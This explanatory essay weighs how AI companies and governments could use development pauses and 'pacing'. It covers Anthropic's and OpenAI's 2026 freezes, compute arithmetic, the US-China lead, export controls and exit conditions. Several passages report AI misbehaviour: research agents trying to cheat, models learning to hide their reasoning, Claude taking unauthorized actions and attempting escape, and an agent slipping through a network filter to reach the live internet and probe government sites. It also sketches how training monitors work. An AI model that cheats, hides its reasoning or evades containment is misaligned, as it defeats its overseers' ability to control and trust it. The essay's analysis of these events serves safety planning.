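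These results come from problems that already have a test, but some of the most worrying failures are so rare or new that nobody has built one for them. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where many alignment problems seem to start. In 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, the AIs doing the research tried to cheat, and a monitor caught these attempts largely because the model still wrote out its reasoning. AI can probably do a lot of alignment research quickly where success is easy to score, but people will still have to judge whether the scores are meaningful.

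### The promises of 2023

No leading laboratory announced a pause after the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month one. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google, Anthropic and Meta all released new models by the end of July, none of them clearly stronger than GPT-4. The companies could therefore have followed much of the letter without changing their plans, as critics of the proposed pause had predicted.

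The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Some progress on rules happened without a pause. In July seven American companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect them from theft, but they accepted no audit of the kind the letter proposed and no penalty for breaking their promises.

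OpenAI made a more definite promise that month. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

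The team did produce research, including an influential study of whether weak AI models can supervise stronger ones. Anthropic later set Claude to work on the same problem. But no outsider could check whether the pledge was kept, and it had no schedule for delivering the chips.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was fixed at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's compute grows 2.8-fold a year, a fifth of its current supply will be about 0.3% of its supply in four years. A pledge meant to keep safety research in step with capabilities should be a share of each year's compute.

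### Anthropic's freeze in the spring of 2026

Anthropic did not announce the best-documented use of time so far until months later. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized models for their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

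In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems, and each of these had to be repaired and pass a new certification before models could train on it again.

At about the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers to safeguards. It stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

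These efforts had definite tasks, staff and exit conditions, and the freeze produced a count of faults found and fixed. They did not solve the problem. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and suspects that remaining flaws contributed to the incidents it disclosed that summer. The security work also did not cover testing by outside organizations, where those incidents happened.

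After the incidents, Anthropic stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a monitor that can block a model's attempt to escape. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had earlier argued it had no immediate need to pause. Anthropic restarted in stages so that the hardest cases didn't hold up ordinary work. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

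### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to look for misbehavior.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company strengthened the barriers around programs that models write and tightened limits on internet access. The company also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all the training that involved tools such as web search. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators report a serious breach,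 staff must stop the work unless they can rule the breach out within 30 minutes. Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored.

OpenAI was vaguer about alignment. It said it was applying its main techniques to more stages of training and would demand stronger evidence of good behavior, but it published no results showing that its models had improved. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many people or chips it moved.

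OpenAI was also losing people who could have spent the time on alignment research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without the pause.

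The new barriers failed within about a month. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed a model could not reach the live internet.

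This time the condition for ending the pause was narrow. OpenAI would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for others. It resumed on October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

Both pauses improved containment, which helps because a model that can't escape does less harm while researchers study it. Neither pause was long enough for much alignment research. Finding out why a model looks for gaps in a filter takes much longer than closing one, which an engineer can do within days.

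### Anthropic's delay and its research priorities

Anthropic's six-week delay has the broader aim of better protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and better aligning the next model it trains. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. Their new projects also include monitoring and safeguards. Amodei concedes that ongoing research will make up some of the lost time, but "far from all" of it.

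The staff transfers are the most convincing part, because people who are securing model weights can't also be improving the next training run. The delay is harder to judge from outside. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Regular reports on how the company uses its chips would be better evidence than either comment.

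Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It has not published what progress would satisfy it, although it gave its own teams strict criteria in the spring. The delay was still under way in early December, so Anthropic had announced how it would use the time but had no results to show.

On December 3 the company's interpretability team explained its new priorities. For years it had mainly tried to fully understand AI models by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model does not put into words and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind had reported a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

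The delay did not cause this shift, which Lindsey says took place over the past year. The team changed its priorities because investigators needed to know what models were "thinking" during the summer's incidents, and written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide. But even six months is more than four times as long as the delay, so little of the research will be ready when training resumes in January. The new priorities also have a drawback if the problem needs many years, as Lifland believes, because fewer people will be working on the full explanation that might eventually be necessary.

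Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the theory behind all this. He takes Amodei to believe that excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The record of 2026 fits both points, since companies that stopped to repair filters, sandboxes and training environments found faults and fixed many of them, but these repairs are weak evidence about systems that can outthink their builders.

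### Six weeks of everything or a year of a little

How much research could six weeks hold if a company gave it everything? In the illustrative company described by Larsen and Dean, 4 percent of the compute goes to research that does not advance capabilities. Over a year that adds up to

52 × 0.04 = 2.08 weeks of the company's entire compute.

Six weeks with every chip on such research would supply 6 weeks' worth, or nearly three times as much as the whole year.

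No company would do quite that. In the same example, 19 percent of the compute serves customers, 4 percent runs filters against misuse and 7 percent sits idle. If the company left those shares unchanged and moved only the compute used for capabilities research, 68 percent would be available for alignment research. Over six weeks, that would equal 4.1 weeks of the company's full compute, about twice what alignment research usually gets in a year.

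Research output would grow much less than compute. Raising alignment research's share of the company's chips from 4 to 100 percent gives it 25 times as many chips overnight, but not 25 times as many researchers or good ideas. Staff who arrive from other teams need weeks to learn the work. Some of the most useful work, such as securing a network or judging whether a warning is a false alarm, needs people more than chips. When each experiment depends on the last, extra chips can make each one larger or faster, but researchers still have to run them one after another.

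Suppose that the rate of output grows as compute raised to some power *a*, so that *a* = 1 means doubling the chips doubles the output. Measured in weeks of ordinary output, the six weeks produce

6 × 25^*a*,

which exceeds the year's 52 only if *a* is greater than about 0.67. If output grows with the square root of compute (*a* = 0.5), the six weeks produce 30 weeks' worth of ordinary research. That is a large gain for six weeks, but well short of a year's work. Nobody has measured *a*. AI researchers would probably raise it, since they can turn chips into experiments without waiting for new staff.

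A company could also spread the same compute over the year. An ordinary year that includes six weeks at 100 percent uses 7.84 weeks of the company's full compute, about the same as running at a steady 15 percent all year. With square-root returns, the year with the burst produces 76 weeks of ordinary output and the steady year produces 101. The steady year also gives sequential projects time to finish and new staff time to learn, and the company can start it without waiting for a pause.

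Another advantage of the burst is that it stops capabilities research for six weeks, while the steady plan only cuts it from 64 to about 53 percent of compute. The burst can also come right after the company has trained a new model, when researchers have the most to learn and have not yet used the model to build a stronger one. A company that wants both could raise the steady share now and use the year to prepare a queue of experiments, with code, staff and scoring ready when the chips become free.

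## Handling rivals and ending an AI slowdown

A laboratory that uses its chips for alignment research for six weeks also gives its competitors six weeks to gain on it. Whether it can do this without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead and on whether the competitors would keep going at the same speed.

### How much lead there is to spend

The leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei also writes that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the lead over China at six to nine months. According to a comment on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), which uses an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23, 2026, with a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed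 six months earlier, on April 23. Release dates leave out any stronger models that companies keep to themselves, so the true gap may be larger.

Who gains from a slowdown depends on who joins it. If one company stops, its American competitors can catch up within months. If all the American companies slow down together, Chinese labs gain on them. If both countries slow down, anyone who keeps working outside the agreement gains, and so do the current leaders, because an agreed slowdown tends to preserve their lead.

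In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current gap between American and Chinese models matters less than the gap that would remain if the United States slowed down. Chinese laboratories owe part of their progress to America, through smuggled chips, espionage and especially *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal.

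A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *L* be the American lead in months, and *s* the share of Chinese progress that slows in proportion when American progress does. Before China draws level, the United States can delay its own models by

*L* ÷ (1 − *s*).

If Chinese laboratories don't slow down when American companies do (*s* = 0), a nine-month lead allows nine months of delay, whether American companies stop for nine months or run at half speed for eighteen. If Chinese laboratories slow down half as much as American companies (*s* = 0.5), the same lead allows eighteen months. Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months would then allow one to two years of delay, about the extra time he hopes for. With *s* at zero, most of that range would fall short. The value of *s* is unknown, but it would be low at first because Chinese laboratories could keep distilling models that American companies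 had already released.

A lead in chips may last longer than a lead in models. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, and Parrack (2026) estimates about nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. The American laboratory could use its lead for safety work and still match Chinese research with only some of its chips. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

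Parrack adds that pacing, or slowing AI development without stopping it, might not slow progress much overall if it prevents accidents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

The argument has weak points, several of which Parrack discusses. China could pool its chips in one project. Even if America had nine times as many chips as China, an American laboratory with less than a ninth of its country's chips would then have less compute than the Chinese project. Export controls could also fail, or a spy could copy an American model's weights and end the American lead overnight. America would still have its chips, but it would lose the months of safety research that the lead was supposed to allow.

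### Export controls as an imposed delay

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Controls like these slow the rival directly, so they don't strictly count as bought time. But the chipmaker Nvidia lost sales, Huawei gained a protected home market, and both sides had to decide what to do with the delay.

Chinese laboratories learned to get more out of limited computing power. Nvidia designed slower chips that met the first rules, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train V3, the basis of the model that made it famous in early 2025. By then, Washington had banned those chips too. Others evaded the rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese laboratories smuggled chips, used American compute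 through foreign data centers, and distilled American models through thousands of fake accounts.

Huawei developed its own AI chips but could not make nearly enough. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller than those figures suggest, presumably because Chinese companies also run many Nvidia chips.

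The United States used the time well to build up its AI industry but protected that industry badly. American companies bought enormous numbers of chips and trained larger models on them, and in 2022 Congress approved about $39 billion in subsidies for domestic chip factories. But Parrack, citing RAND, writes that frontier AI labs are not on track to defend themselves against a hostile state.

Washington was also inconsistent about the controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough to extend America's lead. Within a week, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

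After four years of controls, the United States thus had seven to nine times China's compute, but its models were only 6 to 12 months ahead. This short lead does not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese models might have been level by now without them. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has a commercial interest in tighter rules. Still, judging by the figures it cites, Huawei's factories seem to threaten the American lead less than distillation and smuggling do. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now backs three more bills on chips, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

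Export controls also complicate any deal to slow down. The most obvious thing Washington could offer Beijing is relief from chip controls, just as it offered Japan a ban on new bases in 1922. But Amodei wants to keep the controls while the two countries talk. In September 2026, China was calling the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

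### Who should stop first

Many people in the industry agree that it should at least be possible to slow AI development. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which helps explain how so many rivals could sign. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

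Amodei wants to slow AI development but not halt it, and he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His plan starts with measures one company can take alone, moves to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with trying to coordinate with China. Competitors cannot legally make some of these agreements without government help.

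The AI Futures Project would reverse much of that order. Lifland proposes that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

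The two plans differ mainly because of the dispute over how much time alignment needs. The American lead might cover most of a slowdown lasting a year or two but not one lasting many years, so Lifland's plan depends on a deal with China.

Pausing first could let China gain by prolonging the talks, much as Iran finished its plant at Isfahan while negotiating with Europe. A planner would need to set a deadline for the talks and decide beforehand what evidence would show that China was negotiating in bad faith.

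Other people want companies to stop whether or not anyone follows. Scott Alexander calls this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and argues against it in *Against SURA*. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so he places much of the remaining hope in careful companies reaching dangerous AI first and using their lead to make it safe. Companies could not do that if they had already stopped or had lost their most safety-minded staff.

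This fallback resembles the "surgical" pause that Alexander described in 2023. It could last no longer than the lead, which means a few months for one company. All the American companies together could sustain it for 6 to 12 months, or longer if the slowdown also held China back.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the programmer Vitalik Buterin has a different objection. He thinks careful companies racing so that they can pause later behave almost exactly like companies racing to dominate, since both believe they are the good ones. If every laboratory and country reasoned this way, they would all accelerate. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare in case a global pause fails, but expects reasonable calls to stop would help even then.

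Irving (2026) says in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander is attacking a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the stronger version, one company stops its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and moves the staff to alignment research and products. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and could adapt the definition as others joined.

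Some rough numbers show why the condition matters. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, imagines that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Suppose also that the chance would be 95 percent if everyone paused, and that *p* is the probability that others follow Anthropic's example. If Anthropic stops for good, the chance of a good outcome is

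0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*),

which beats 80 percent only if *p* is above 57 percent. Now suppose that Anthropic resumes when nobody follows, and that the lost time cuts its chance of success from 80 to 75 percent. Replacing 0.60 with 0.75, pausing is worthwhile if *p* is above 25 percent. These numbers are invented or guessed, but resuming will lower the bar whenever a company believes that its own participation makes the world safer.

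Irving concedes that a conditional pause may be harder to arrange than it looks. The company has to decide whether its competitors have really stopped, and whether they would have stopped if it had waited a little longer. Companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. A competitor could announce a pause that it had planned for other reasons, or refuse to pause in the hope of gaining a lead.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, rejects pauses more generally, because halting AI and then resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder. The position could be worse because rivals had caught up, unused chips and methods had piled up, or the public had lost patience with pausing. This is a strong objection to a pause with no plan for using the time. It is weaker if the company or country that pauses comes out with better security and a better understanding of its models, since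 those are worth some loss of lead.

Leicht favors pacing and expects politicians to try it soon, perhaps without waiting for a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a careful method, politicians may shut down a laboratory or ban new models. That is a good reason to build the tools requested in the July statement, even for people who hope never to use them.

### What inspectors could see

Amodei would check promises mainly through *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In his first essay on pacing, he writes that they would verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

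He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, but those supervisors have a mixed record. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified problems but not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators who can only report a dangerous training run might have the same trouble, so they need a way to quickly reach someone with the power to stop it.

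Evaluators would also miss work that a company does where they have no access. Leicht warns that if AI systems build their successors rapidly, evaluators may struggle to tell whether even the work they can see is proceeding safely, and that much could go wrong between two quarterly reports.

Auditors have a simpler task when they check how a company uses its chips. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish all the code and results from that 25 percent, with limited exceptions, and so would have little reason to use those chips to get ahead of its competitors.

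Leicht thinks limits on inputs such as compute are easy to game. For example, a company could sell computing to a friendly firm that does capabilities research on its behalf, and auditors would record this as serving a customer. An audit also measures how many chips researchers use, not what they discover. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government test models regularly, partly on private benchmarks that companies can't train for, and tighten the limits if capabilities rose too fast. These tests would catch a better algorithm that the audit had missed, but only if the company handed over its strongest model.

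Checking whether another country has slowed down is harder. Carlsmith thinks chips offer some leverage, because frontier AI needs large numbers of them and they come from a very specific supply chain. Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, and each improvement makes any hidden chips more useful. So a country that hid 5 percent of its compute might pose little danger in the first year of an agreement but a serious danger in the fifth. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program with tens of thousands of staff, and secret work on algorithms would need far fewer people.

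The AI Futures Project proposes a "verified slowdown" in which laboratories would disclose everything except their model weights, Axios reports, so that outsiders could check their work. This would reveal much more than an audit of chips. But it would also give everyone the best algorithms, including anyone with hidden chips, so the more laboratories disclose, the more thoroughly inspectors would have to account for chips.

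### Four ways to end a slowdown

A planner also has to decide what will end the slowdown. The table compares four possible exit conditions.

| Exit condition | Who decides | If alignment research stalls | How it could end early | How it could last forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Whoever set the date | Development resumes anyway | A rival releases a stronger model | Repeated extensions |
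| Accepted safety argument | A regulator or outside assessors | Development stays stopped | Political or commercial pressure on the assessors | Nobody can meet the standard |
| Compute limit lifted in steps | A regulator, using tests of capability | Models still improve, but slowly | New chips and methods outgrow the limit | The regulator never finds it safe to lift |
| International agreement | The governments that signed it | Governments have to agree on an extension | One government leaves or cheats | Each government can veto the next step |

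**A fixed period** is the easiest to check and requires no agreement about what is safe. It suits work that engineers can schedule, such as repairing training environments or securing a network. It works poorly for open-ended research, because nobody can predict when the findings will come.

Irving's proposal also lets a company end its pause if competitors do not follow. The company's directors could write down the test for this in advance, so that the decision does not depend on their mood. For instance, they might resume training after 60 days unless two other leading companies had stopped theirs and let evaluators confirm it.

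**A safety argument**, often called a safety case, sets out evidence that a model's risks are acceptable. Requiring one to end a pause ties the delay to its purpose. Lifland and colleagues think a limit on risk is the best arrangement if assessors can run it well. Under such a limit, a company could gain by choosing a safer algorithm, even one that was ten times less efficient, and could move faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety.

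But they also warn that such judgments are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed decisions. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. Amodei also wants the government to have that power, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The gain-of-function pause shows how long such a procedure can take when nobody has good figures for the main risk.

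**A compute limit** avoids most arguments about safety, but it can lose its effect without anyone deciding to end it. If a company may use only 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research but keeps buying chips, it could be back to its earlier amount of research compute after about 17 months, probably with better algorithms. The regulator would have to keep lowering the share or cap the total. It would also need to state what would justify raising the limit, such as a set of safety results, because otherwise the limit would be based only on caution.

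**An international agreement** could last much longer than a company's own pause, because neither country would be giving up its lead, but it would be the hardest to end well. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", in which an institution approves the next step once it is safe enough. To approve a step, the institution has to study the proposed model, and rival countries may have to share secret algorithms. Governments might therefore agree on how to stop years before they agree on how to restart. Carlsmith also worries that such an institution could concentrate too much power over AI.

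An agreement can end early even if the inspections work. The United States left the Iran deal while Iran was keeping to the limits, and a new American president or Chinese leader could abandon an AI agreement too. The damage would depend on what each side could do in the first few months afterward. If both had kept large stocks of idle chips, they might race harder than before.

People disagree about whether an AI pause might last forever. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in the field. In this view, recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and investors frighten easily. Once they left, AI would advance only through slow improvements in chips, and humanity might never build superintelligence. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Katja Grace, 2026) considers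 this risk low because people would hardly forget a technology that promised so much.

Grace is probably right about forever, but wolajacy has a reasonable point about the next decade. A complete halt would remove much of the reason to invest in new data centers, and a company that had built them with borrowed money could fail while it waited. Pacing would do much less financial harm. A rule that sent 70 percent of compute to customers would give companies more to sell, although investors who had paid for superintelligence might still be disappointed.

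Leicht recommends using input limits, safety standards and speed limits in sequence, and exit conditions can be combined too. A government could set a date for deciding whether a safety argument is good enough and announce in advance what will happen if the assessors have not agreed by then. For example, companies might resume training under a strict compute limit while the most dangerous work stayed suspended. This would prevent slow assessors from keeping everything stopped and companies from returning to full speed just by waiting.
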